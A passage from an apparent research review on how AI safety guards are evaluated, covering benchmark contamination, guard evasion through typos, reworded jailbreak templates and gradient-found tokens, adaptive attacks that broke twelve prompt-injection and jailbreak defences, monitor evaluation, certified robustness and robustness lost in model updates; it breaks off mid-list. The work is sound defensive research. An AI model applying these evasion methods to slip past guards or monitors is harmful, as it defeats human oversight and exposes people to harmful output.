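Contamination means that a model's training data included test prompts or close copies of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an example: WildChat, which developers use as training data, overlaps with safety evaluations. Researchers found the overlap by searching for eight-word sequences that occurred in both. Such a search misses paraphrases, and outsiders can't run it if a developer keeps the training data private.

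Some guard developers have checked their training data for overlap with test data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which trains a guard for AI agents, found no shared run of ten or more words between its training data and two benchmarks. *StepGuard* (2026) looked for similar meanings instead of identical wording. Its training and test sets described similar software tools, but a model trained on filtered data did not do systematically worse. Contamination therefore can't be assumed to explain every high score.

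It can be hard to tell why a detector does well on one benchmark and badly on another. *GuardNet* (2026) tested protectai-v2, a widely used detector, and reported a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on data that overlapped with public collections, but 0.000 on 200 unseen examples from JailbreakBench. The paper calls this memorisation. But protectai-v2 is built to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. A plain request for malware contains no hidden instruction, so the detector may have failed because this was a different task. JailbreakBench is also one of the benchmarks that Young counted as public, so whether a test set is new depends on the model and its release date.

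A guard can score lower on a test that doesn't match its policy, even without contamination. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of prompt injections against AI agents. It wrongly flagged about the same share of harmless cases in both tests, 9% and 10%, so a different threshold does not explain the gap. Its training categories cover harmful content, and a prompt injection that tells an agent to forward a file may contain none.

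### Changing the wording but not the request

A cleaner test keeps the harmful request the same and changes only its form. Bassani and Sanchez, the European Commission researchers who tested 15 guards, did this with 100 plainly unsafe prompts and used 100 harmless prompts as a control. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the unsafe prompts in their original form. It missed 20% when the researchers put one typo in each keyword and counted the most effective kind of typo for each prompt, and 32% when they rewrote the prompts by hand with euphemisms and other indirect wording.

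The study's harmless control prompts help distinguish robustness from over-flagging. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every misspelt unsafe prompt, but it also flagged between 40% and 62% of the misspelt harmless prompts, compared with 3% of the originals. It had apparently learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of harm. In one encoding, it flagged every message, harmful or harmless, while the 8B version flagged none. An academic guard called MD-Judge caught every unsafe request placed in 84 public jailbreak templates, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless requests in those templates.

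Bassani and Sanchez then looked for direct evidence that guards had learned particular attacks. One published attack places a request inside nested fictional scenes. The four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of these requests, even when the researchers counted the most effective scene for each one. When the researchers reworded the template but kept its logic and the same requests, these models missed between 29% and 98%. Three of the four had also flagged more than 90% of the harmless requests in every version of the original template, so they were probably reacting to the template. But the new wording was also harder for other guards. Llama Guard 3 8B's miss rate rose from 15% to 68%, so familiarity with the old wording may explain only part of Granite Guardian's increase.

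Training on an attack did not reliably protect against new instances of it. IBM had trained Granite Guardian on prompts with extra tokens appended by a gradient-based search. When Bassani and Sanchez ran the same kind of search against the Granite Guardian models, adding four new tokens got prompts past them 93% to 100% of the time. The other guards each stopped less than a fifth of these prompts.

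### Fitting a model to its benchmark

A benchmark score can be too high even if no test prompt ever enters the training data. Developers usually compare several versions of a guard and keep the one with the best score. Suppose that 20 versions would each flag 80% of all harmful prompts of some kind, and that the benchmark has 100 such prompts. Chance alone then spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

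$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or four points. The best of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner would therefore score about 87.5%, although it is no better than the other 19. Versions of one guard share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller in practice, and so does a longer benchmark. Selection can plausibly add a few points to a score, but it can't account for a drop like Qwen3Guard's.

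Good scores may also fail to carry over because guards learn the style of the benchmark. Public test prompts, like the public data on which developers train guards, often state their harmful purpose openly or use a well-known jailbreak template. A guard can then do well on both by learning which words and phrases usually go with a harmful label. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation suite for language models, checks for such uneven learning by comparing each model's best and worst categories within a test. The average gap was 47 points for jailbreak robustness, compared with 13.6 points for robustness to inputs unlike the training data. The paper likens current safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on others. Some kinds of jailbreak are harder than others, though, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models overfit.

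Training a guard on more varied data does not always help it detect new kinds of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained one guard with examples of six kinds of failure and tested it on a seventh. For comparison, it also trained six guards with one extra kind each and counted a conversation as flagged if any of the six flagged it. The more varied training helped reliably on some test sets, such as one on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its overseers. On others, it made little difference or made results worse.

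### Attackers choose last

Even a clean benchmark usually reports an average, while an attacker can pick whatever works best. Across the 84 public templates in Bassani and Sanchez's study, Llama Guard 3 8B missed an average of 10% of unsafe requests. If an attacker could use the best template for each request, Llama Guard 3 8B and eight of the other guards missed every request. The templates had been on the internet for some time, so a benchmark could have included them all and still reported the 10% average.

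Researchers learned this from a series of failed defences for image classifiers. Some attacks follow the slope, or gradient, of the classifier's loss. A defence can stop these attacks by making the gradient useless, without making the classifier any more robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, while others added randomness or ran such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

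The team developed an attack technique for each type of obstacle and stayed within each paper's limits on the attacker. It circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training and kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of an obfuscated gradient. One is that random changes to an image succeed where an attack that follows the gradient fails. They cautioned that the signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to use the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the signs do not identify all cases, so a weak defence can pass the checklist, just as it can pass a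 fixed set of attacks.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by the time of their study. They selected 13 recent defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had undergone adaptive testing, and circumvented every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Others had maximised a quantity that was a poor guide to whether the attack would succeed, so an attack could find the maximum and still fail.

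The successful attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original papers. They used no new techniques, but they required a close study of each defence to find the part that mattered. No single attack would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing can't be automated. Most of the defences added no robustness once the team had adjusted its attacks, although the team did not reduce every classifier's accuracy to zero and allowed that some of the underlying ideas might have merit. The researchers who had proposed the defences accepted the results in 12 cases and did not reply in the thirteenth.

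Adversarial training has lasted better than most alternatives because it computes new attacks against the model throughout training. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says in its review of the field that the method still holds up in experiments, but that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not carry over from one type of attack to another.

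### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models repeated much of this history. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier, because many researchers reused fixed lists of old jailbreaks or ran general-purpose attacks on a small budget. In their test of twelve defences, mentioned earlier, adaptive attacks mostly succeeded more than 90% of the time, despite reported rates near zero. The defences included adding protective instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs with a separate detector, and relying on a secret check that the attacker is assumed not to know.

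For each defence, the team picked whichever of its attack methods seemed most likely to work. These included gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, and an evolutionary search in which a language model proposes changes to earlier attempts. Each method uses the result of one attempt to choose the next. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The team checked successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the automated judge.

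Two defences that add instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks, but the adaptive search succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with the search. The search got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary workplace instructions, so a detector could not have flagged them without also blocking far more harmless text.

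MELON, a defence for AI agents, runs the agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. An attacker who knew nothing about this check succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95%. Keeping the check secret therefore provided some protection, but much less than the original results implied.

Nasr and colleagues' results show that the defences they tested can't stop a capable and persistent attacker, but not how often an ordinary user would get past them. They assumed an attacker with ample computing power and did not try to measure how much effort each defence adds. Their search against the detectors also received each detector's confidence score, which a commercial service would normally hide. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants in 100%,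 but the human figure counts a case as a success if any participant succeeded.

The same sensitivity affects monitors that look for harmful behaviour by AI agents. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found miss rates from under 1% to as much as 23%, depending on how well the attacks had been prepared.

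### What fixed suites are still good for

A bad score is still useful evidence. Bassani and Sanchez say their own tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that the tests can reveal weaknesses but not rule them out. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a fixed benchmark is a reasonable way to check that a detector still stops them.

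Fixed suites also show changes between versions. *aiXamine* found that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of one safety test and below 70 in three others, and that its successor partly closed the gaps. A drop would be just as easy to see. If an update takes a guard from 95% to 80% on a large suite, the guard provides less protection than before, even if the suite predicts new attacks poorly.

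A higher score after an update is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the new version on prompts that the old one failed. The two checks that exposed Granite Guardian's weaknesses would help show whether the new version has learned more than the old wordings. One uses harmless requests in the same templates, and the other uses harmful requests in reworded templates.

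## What does a certificate of robustness guarantee, and when does it stop applying?

Calling an AI model "certified" can mean that it comes with a mathematical proof, the kind of certificate introduced earlier, or that an organisation approved it after it passed a set of tests. Approval is evidence about the attacks the testers tried, while a proof also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within its stated limit.

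Most safety models have at best an approval from testers rather than a proof of robustness. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safety claims for guards such as Llama Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers depend entirely on red-teaming. An approval applies only to the version that the testers examined. A proof also applies to only one set of weights, although it can look more permanent.

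Exact proof methods determine whether a successful attack exists within the limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that these methods had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Conservative methods handle larger networks. They either prove that no attack exists within the limit or give no result, and they may give no result even when the model is robust. A model without a certificate may therefore still be hard to attack.

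### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and his co-authors avoided the size limit with a method that requires no knowledge of how a classifier works inside. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and return the class that gets the most votes.
3. From the vote counts, calculate a lower bound on the winning class's true share of the votes and an upper bound on the share of any other class.
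4. Convert these two bounds into a distance within which no change to the image can alter the winner.

The formula for the last step is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is the lower bound on the winner's share, and $p_B$ is the upper bound on the runner-up's. The function $\Phi(z)$ gives the probability that a standard normal random number falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, 90% of such numbers fall below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. $R$ is called the certified radius and is a Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

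The proof works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and his co-authors worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. It is one whose boundary runs straight across the direction of the attack. With two classes, a shift of length $\|\delta\|$ can reduce the winner's share to

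$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

but no further. The winner keeps its majority as long as this number is above one half, which is true whenever $\|\delta\| < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This bound is the best possible for anyone who knows only the vote shares, because some classifier with the same shares would fail just outside the radius.

Nobody can compute the true shares for a large network, so the method estimates them. In the main experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label and another 100,000 to bound its share. The probability of reporting too large a radius was at most 0.1% for each image. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the method can't report a radius above about $3.8\sigma$.

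The guarantee is strict, but it covers only small changes to an image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At a radius of 2, the best classifier reached only 19%. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 covers a complete change to one pixel or a change of about 3% to each of 1,000 pixels. More noise allows larger radii but makes ordinary images harder to recognise. The classifier tuned for a radius of 3 labelled only 44% of the test images correctly.

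The certificate applies to the whole voting procedure. If an operator runs the classifier just once on the original image to save computing power, the certificate doesn't cover the answer.

### What retraining does to the radius

Suppose a safety model sorts images into two classes, "safe" and "unsafe". With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Let $\sigma = 0.5$, and suppose the model calls 90% of the noisy copies of a particular image unsafe. Treating that share as exact, the certified radius is

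$$0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.90) \approx 0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64.$$

The developer then retrains the model on new data, which moves its decision boundaries, and the share falls to 70%. The radius becomes

$$0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.70) \approx 0.5 \times 0.52 = 0.26.$$

If the share falls to 50%, the radius is zero, and below 50% the model gives the wrong answer even without an attack.

An attack of size 0.4 could, at worst, reduce the old model's unsafe votes from 90% to about 68%, so the image would still be blocked. The same attack could reduce the new model's unsafe votes from 70% to about 39%, which might let the image through. It might not, because the worst-case classifier in the proof may be very different from the retrained one.

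An ordinary accuracy test would miss this loss because it records only which label wins. Both versions classify the unaltered image as unsafe, one by 90 votes to 10 and the other by 70 to 30. The old proof still holds, but only for the old weights, so the developer has to count the votes again to get a bound for the new ones.

The theorem holds for any classifier, so only the vote shares have to be measured again, but this takes a lot of computing. Certifying a single ImageNet image took 110 seconds on the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used, so 10,000 images would have taken almost 13 days on one processor.

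### Erase-and-check

Adding small amounts of noise to pixels has no direct equivalent for words. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) used a different argument to certify a filter for harmful prompts. Their method, erase-and-check, defends against attackers who add tokens to a harmful request to confuse the filter but leave the request itself unchanged.

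In the simplest case, the attacker adds tokens only at the end. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, running the filter again after each erasure, until it has erased $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure blocks the prompt.

Suppose that the original request is $P$ and the attacker adds a string $\alpha$ of no more than $d$ tokens. At some point the procedure will have erased exactly $\alpha$, and the filter will be looking at $P$ alone. If the filter flags $P$, no choice of $\alpha$ can help. Over a set of harmful prompts, this gives

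$$\text{detection rate on } P + \alpha \;\ge\; \text{filter's detection rate on } P \qquad \text{for every } |\alpha| \le d.$$

The certified figure is therefore the filter's detection rate on clean prompts, which testers can measure without running any attacks. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model they trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. These rates are also the guaranteed minimum for the same prompts with up to $d$ extra tokens.

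In tests without the erasing step, the DistilBERT filter caught every harmful prompt in its clean form but missed all of them after an attack added 20 tokens. With the full procedure and $d = 20$, the same attack can't succeed on any of those prompts.

Retraining the filter changes the certified rate by exactly as much as it changes detection on clean prompts. If a new version flags 85% of them instead of 92%, the certified rate falls to 85%. The limit $d$ stays the same, but fewer prompts are protected. Measuring the new rate is quick because the filter runs only once on each clean prompt. Even if the rate stays at 92%, the new version may miss different requests than the old one did.

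The guarantee gets much more expensive if the attacker may put tokens anywhere. When the attacker can scatter up to $d$ of them through the prompt, the procedure has to try every way of removing up to $d$ tokens. For a prompt of 15 tokens and $d = 3$, that makes

$$1 + 15 + 105 + 455 = 576$$

versions, compared with four if the attacker can only add to the end. With $d = 6$, the DistilBERT version took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

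Every extra check is also another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless fragments, and its errors were independent, it would block 0.4% of harmless prompts after four checks and 44% after 576. Kumar and colleagues largely avoided this by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of harmless prompts. With $d = 6$, their filter let 99.2% of the harmless test prompts through. A later round of training without shortened prompts could make the filter flag harmless fragments again, even if it performed as well as before on whole prompts.

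A faster variant checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions. It caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in tests, but it has no certificate, because it may skip the one version that contains only the original request. An operator who switched to it to save time would lose the certificate even though the filter itself had not changed.

### Certificates for language models in 2025 and 2026

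Newer work tries to cover changes to the request itself. SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of not producing a jailbreak, then with $N$ copies the defence holds with probability

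$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this is 99.4% for $\alpha = 0.8$ but only 62% for $\alpha = 0.5$. To calculate $\alpha$, the proof assumes that an attack fails whenever at least a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. In its experiments, attack success declined gradually as more characters changed, so the paper used a weaker assumption, that attacks fail with a stated probability. That probability comes from tests on known attacks, so the guarantee is partly empirical. A new main model that reads misspelt text better could also make attacks more likely to work after their characters change.

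Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, count changed tokens instead. Their method hides most of the user's message at random, asks the model to judge what is left, and takes a majority vote over many such partial copies. The attacker can affect a vote only if at least one changed token is visible. If the message has $N$ tokens, each copy shows $k$ of them and the attacker changes $r$, the probability that a copy shows no changed token is

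$$P_0 = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

The attacker can change at most a fraction $1 - P_0$ of the votes, so the decision is safe if $p_A - (1 - P_0) > \tfrac{1}{2}$.

For a message of 40 tokens with ten visible at a time, a vote share of 0.95 certifies the result against changes to up to two tokens. If an update lowers the share to 0.90, the certificate covers one changed token, and at 0.75 or below it covers none. Training cannot raise the limit above two, because more than half of the copies would show at least one of three changed tokens. Showing only four tokens at a time would raise the limit to six, but the model would then have to classify the message from a tenth of its tokens.

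The algorithm in the paper uses a weaker condition, $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0$, which does not guarantee robustness. In the 40-token example with a share of 0.95, it would certify nine changed tokens, although about 95% of the copies would then show at least one of them and the attacker could control the votes on all of those copies. The experiments don't depend on this condition. In them, Cheng and colleagues reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this doesn't prove robustness. They first had to fine-tune the model on partly hidden messages, because an ordinary model's votes on such fragments can be too close to an even split to certify anything.

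A conversation gives the attacker more than one chance. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the simplest bound, which is that a model guaranteed to stay safe with probability at least $p$ in each turn stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $p^k$. For $p = 0.95$, this is 60% after ten turns and 36% after twenty. The paper proposes tighter bounds based on how conversations usually develop, but it estimates the quantities in them by sampling. The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to a reference message, limited to five characters in most of the experiments. Crescendo, an attack that steers a conversation towards a harmful request over several turns, changes the meaning of the messages and is outside that limit.

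Kezins and colleagues tried to get closer to meaning by working inside the model. They took the activations a guard computes just before its final step for 10,000 toxic texts, treated each text's activations as a point, and drew a box around the points. The final step is a weighted sum of the activations, so the lowest score in the box is at a corner and is easy to calculate. If that score is above the guard's threshold, the guard flags every point in the box.

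None of the three trained guards passed this test, whether it used one large box or several small ones. This is not very surprising, because the guards already missed some of the known toxic texts inside the boxes without any attack, scoring them between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. A guard can also fail because of points in a box that no real text produces. Even if a guard passed, the proof would cover only the final step and couldn't show which texts end up inside the box.

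Kezins and colleagues also calculated a less strict certificate, the probability that a guard flags a point drawn from a statistical model of the toxic texts. For the guard based on BERT, an older language model, that probability was 55% at the normal threshold and 100% at a much lower one. But on the team's 200 test texts, the lower threshold raised the share of harmless texts flagged from 6% to 59%.

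### Are the certified limits too small to matter?

Real attackers rarely stay within limits like these, since retelling a request as a story or translating it can change nearly every token. Erase-and-check allows longer additions, but its filter must still recognise the underlying request, and its 92% figure comes from 520 prompts that state their purpose openly. The same problem arises for models that also process images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that certificates suit single components, such as the part that processes images, and that current guarantees largely don't cover attacks on the behaviour of the whole system.

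Defenders of certification reply that only a guarantee, even a narrow one, covers untried attacks. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in earlier tests. A valid certificate can't fail in that way, because more skill or computing power doesn't help an attacker within its limit. An attacker may still get around it with a kind of change that it doesn't cover.

Both points are correct, and how much each matters depends on whether anything forces the attacker to stay within the limit. Nothing does in a chat window, so a proof about two changed tokens adds little protection against someone who can rewrite the whole message. A certificate is more useful where the surrounding system restricts what an attacker can change. *SMSR* (2026), for instance, certifies AI agents that store notes from earlier sessions and look them up later. Its guarantee holds if an attacker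 controls no more than a certain number of the notes under consideration. An operator could help enforce that limit, for example by capping how many notes each user can add. For rewording and gradual persuasion, adaptive testing is still the main evidence, and a certificate for a smaller threat can't replace it.

### Reusing a proof after a small change

Repeating a whole certification after every update can be too slow, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse the old one. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, do this for randomized smoothing. They run the new model on some of the same noisy copies as the old one and count how often the two disagree. From this count they calculate an upper bound $\zeta$ on the disagreement rate for that image. The new model's vote share can't be lower than the old share minus $\zeta$, so the new certified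 radius is at least

$$R_{\text{new}} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A - \zeta).$$

This saves time because a rate close to zero takes far fewer samples to estimate than a rate near one half.

In the earlier example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and an old share of 0.90, a disagreement bound of 0.01 reduces the guaranteed radius only from 0.64 to 0.61. A bound of 0.20 reduces it to 0.26, and one of 0.40 reduces it to zero. The real loss may be smaller, since the formula counts every disagreement as a lost vote for the right answer.

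The theorem covers any change to the model, including retraining, as long as someone measures the disagreement. But Ugare and colleagues tested it only on quantization and on pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. Storing weights as 8-bit integers gave average disagreement bounds below 0.01. In the best case, their method cut certification time from 2.91 hours to 0.71. The gain was smaller for heavier changes, and when 20% of the weights were removed, the method was sometimes slower than certifying from scratch. Retraining can change many more answers than quantization does, so there may be little of the original certification to reuse.

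Other methods reuse exact proofs or bounds on a network's possible outputs:

- *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) keeps a record of how the old proof divided the problem into cases and uses it to guide the new proof. This made verification up to 43 times faster, but the new network still has to pass.
- *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proves a result for a whole range of weights at once, so that it remains valid for any update within the range. A wider range allows larger updates but makes the proof harder to obtain. The paper also has a faster method for updates that change only the last layer.
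- *SHIELD* (2025) derives a limit on how far the weights may move while a model learns a new task. Below that limit, the certificates for earlier tasks remain valid.

A developer can use these methods to check whether an old certificate still holds, but an update may invalidate it. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024), researchers retrained two small networks with proven properties. The network that reads handwritten digits kept its local robustness, but the one from an aircraft collision-avoidance system lost one of its properties. The researchers restored that property by restricting the values that some of the network's units could take, then checked the proof again.

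An attacker can also make the update, since anyone can fine-tune an openly downloadable model. Some developers try to prevent misuse by removing harmful knowledge before release. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that measuring how much harmful information is left can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. Two sets of weights can produce identical outputs but learn at very different speeds. In one example they constructed, both of their measures of harmful information were zero, yet the model recovered the harmful ability after a single training step. A guarantee against fine-tuning would also need to limit how the attacker can train the model.

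Developers can also train a new model to keep the robustness of an old one. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) used a certified image classifier to train several classifiers with newer designs. The new classifiers' average certified radius was up to 8.1% larger than when the same designs were trained in the usual way. The researchers still had to certify each new classifier separately, and even with a larger average radius, some images may have a smaller radius than they had under the old model.

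## Can an update that improves robustness on average lose old protections?

It can, because a robustness score is an average over many inputs. Suppose an old guard model stops 900 of 1,000 attacks and its replacement stops 920. The new model may have kept all 900 and added 20, or it may have lost 60 and gained 80. The totals are the same in both cases, but in the second, 60 attacks that used to fail now work.

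### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, used the term "negative flip" for a test input that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If $y_i$ is the true label of input $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two models' answers, then over $N$ inputs

$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\big].$$

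A positive flip is the reverse, a mistake that the new model corrects. The change in the error rate is the difference between the two flip rates, so it can't be used on its own to work out the size of either.

Flips from right to wrong occur even when nothing about the model has deliberately changed. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one model with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many. Even when the team replaced AlexNet, an early network, with a far more accurate one, about 3% of the images went from right to wrong. Training minimises average error, and many sets of weights reach about the same average while making mistakes on different images.

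The rate can be higher when the new model also has to learn new categories. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary update that added classes changed the answer from right to wrong on 14.0% of test images in one dataset and 9.2% in another. With the best version of the paper's method, the figures were 9.3% and 6.0%. More classes leave less room between them, so a small shift in a boundary changes more answers. A guard that gets a new category of harm could have the same problem, although these experiments used only images and no attacks.

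### Counting lost robustness

Angioni and colleagues extended the idea to inputs under attack. A robustness negative flip is an input on which no attack beat the old model but some attack beats the new one. In their formula,

$$\text{robustness negative flip rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x_j') = y_j \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}^{\text{new}}(x_j'') \neq y_j\big],$$

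$x_j'$ is the most damaging version of image $j$ that the attack found against the old model, and $x_j''$ is the most damaging version it found against the new one. Both differ from the original image by at most $\varepsilon$.

The attacked images for the old and new models are usually different, so testers have to run the attack again on each version. An update moves the decision boundary that the attack tries to cross. A saved image that almost fooled the old model may be far from the new boundary, while another image within the limit that the old model handled easily is now on the wrong side.

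Angioni and colleagues took seven robust classifiers from RobustBench and attacked each of them on 2,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The attack was a 50-step search that could change no colour value by more than 8/255 of its range. They then compared every pair of models as if one were replacing the other. Even when the replacement was more robust overall, it lost between 2.5% and 6.3% of the images, meaning that the attack fooled it but not the old model. The two least robust models had almost the same robust error, 44.15% and 44.05%, a difference of two images, but replacing the first with the second lost 124 images and gained 126.

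The update from model 2 to model 5 is a more realistic case because an operator would have a clear reason to make it. Error on unaltered images falls from 15.48% to 12.89%, and robust error falls from 44.05% to 40.65%, or from 881 images to 813, a net gain of 68. But the robustness negative flip rate is 5.25%, which means 105 images lost robustness, so $105 + 68 = 173$ must have gained it.

| | Model 5 resists every attack tried | An attack beats model 5 | Total |
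|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 resists every attack tried | 1,014 | 105 | 1,119 |
| An attack beats model 2 | 173 | 708 | 881 |
| Total | 1,187 | 813 | 2,000 |

About one in eleven of the images that model 2 protected lost that protection. This could not have been worked out from the totals alone, which are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 813 images losing protection. An ordinary accuracy test would not have detected it either, because in all the CIFAR-10 updates, fewer than about 0.03% of images both lost their robustness and became misclassified without an attack.

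The count of 105 lost images is less certain than the table suggests. Angioni and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of about half a percentage point for the flip rates, so 5.25% is still far above zero. The attack may also have missed weaknesses in the old model, model 2. An image affected by this would count as lost even though model 2 never really protected it. Running several stronger attacks on model 2 would show how many of the 105 images were miscounted this way.

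How much the flips help an attacker depends on how many other attacks already work. An attacker could already succeed against model 2 on 881 images, so 105 new ones add little if the attacker needs only one success. The same flip rate matters more for a safeguard that has stopped nearly every attack, because a single flip may create the only attack that works. It also matters if the attacker has a particular goal, because gains elsewhere don't offset the loss of protection against that goal.

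### Preserving accuracy can destroy robustness

Yan and colleagues had proposed reducing ordinary flips with positive-congruent training, which penalizes differences between the new model's outputs and the old model's, with extra weight on the training images that the old model classified correctly. For two networks of the same design, this cut the negative flip rate on ImageNet from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate. Averaging the outputs of many networks reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many parameters.

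Angioni and colleagues applied positive-congruent training to the same update, fine-tuning model 5 with model 2 as the reference. The usual measures improved. Error on unaltered images fell to 5.35%, less than half that of the untreated model 5, and ordinary negative flips fell from 3.27% to 1.12%. But robust error rose from 40.65% to 84.05%. The robustness negative flip rate was 40.35%, so attacks now succeeded on 807 of the 1,119 images on which model 2 had withstood them.

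The method trains only on unaltered images and does not reward the model for keeping its answers when someone alters an image slightly. It raised robust error in all ten CIFAR-10 updates the team tested, by 15 points on average. An operator who checked only accuracy and ordinary flips would have preferred this method to plain replacement every time.

### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

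The team's own remedy adds attacks to the training. It starts from the new, more robust model and fine-tunes it to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{B}(x_i)} \Big[\gamma\, L\big(y_i, f(x_i')\big) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x_i'), f^{\text{src}}(x_i')\big) + \beta\, \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{\text{old}}(x_i') = y_i\big]\, D\big(f(x_i'), f^{\text{old}}(x_i')\big)\Big].$$

As in any adversarial training, the model $f$ learns from attacked images $x_i'$, but here the attack tries to make the whole bracket as large as possible. The three terms in the bracket have different jobs:

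- The $\gamma$ term is ordinary adversarial training.
- The $\alpha$ term keeps the model close to $f^{\text{src}}$, the new model as it was before this fine-tuning, so that it doesn't lose the improvements that motivated the update. $D$ is half the squared distance between two models' outputs.
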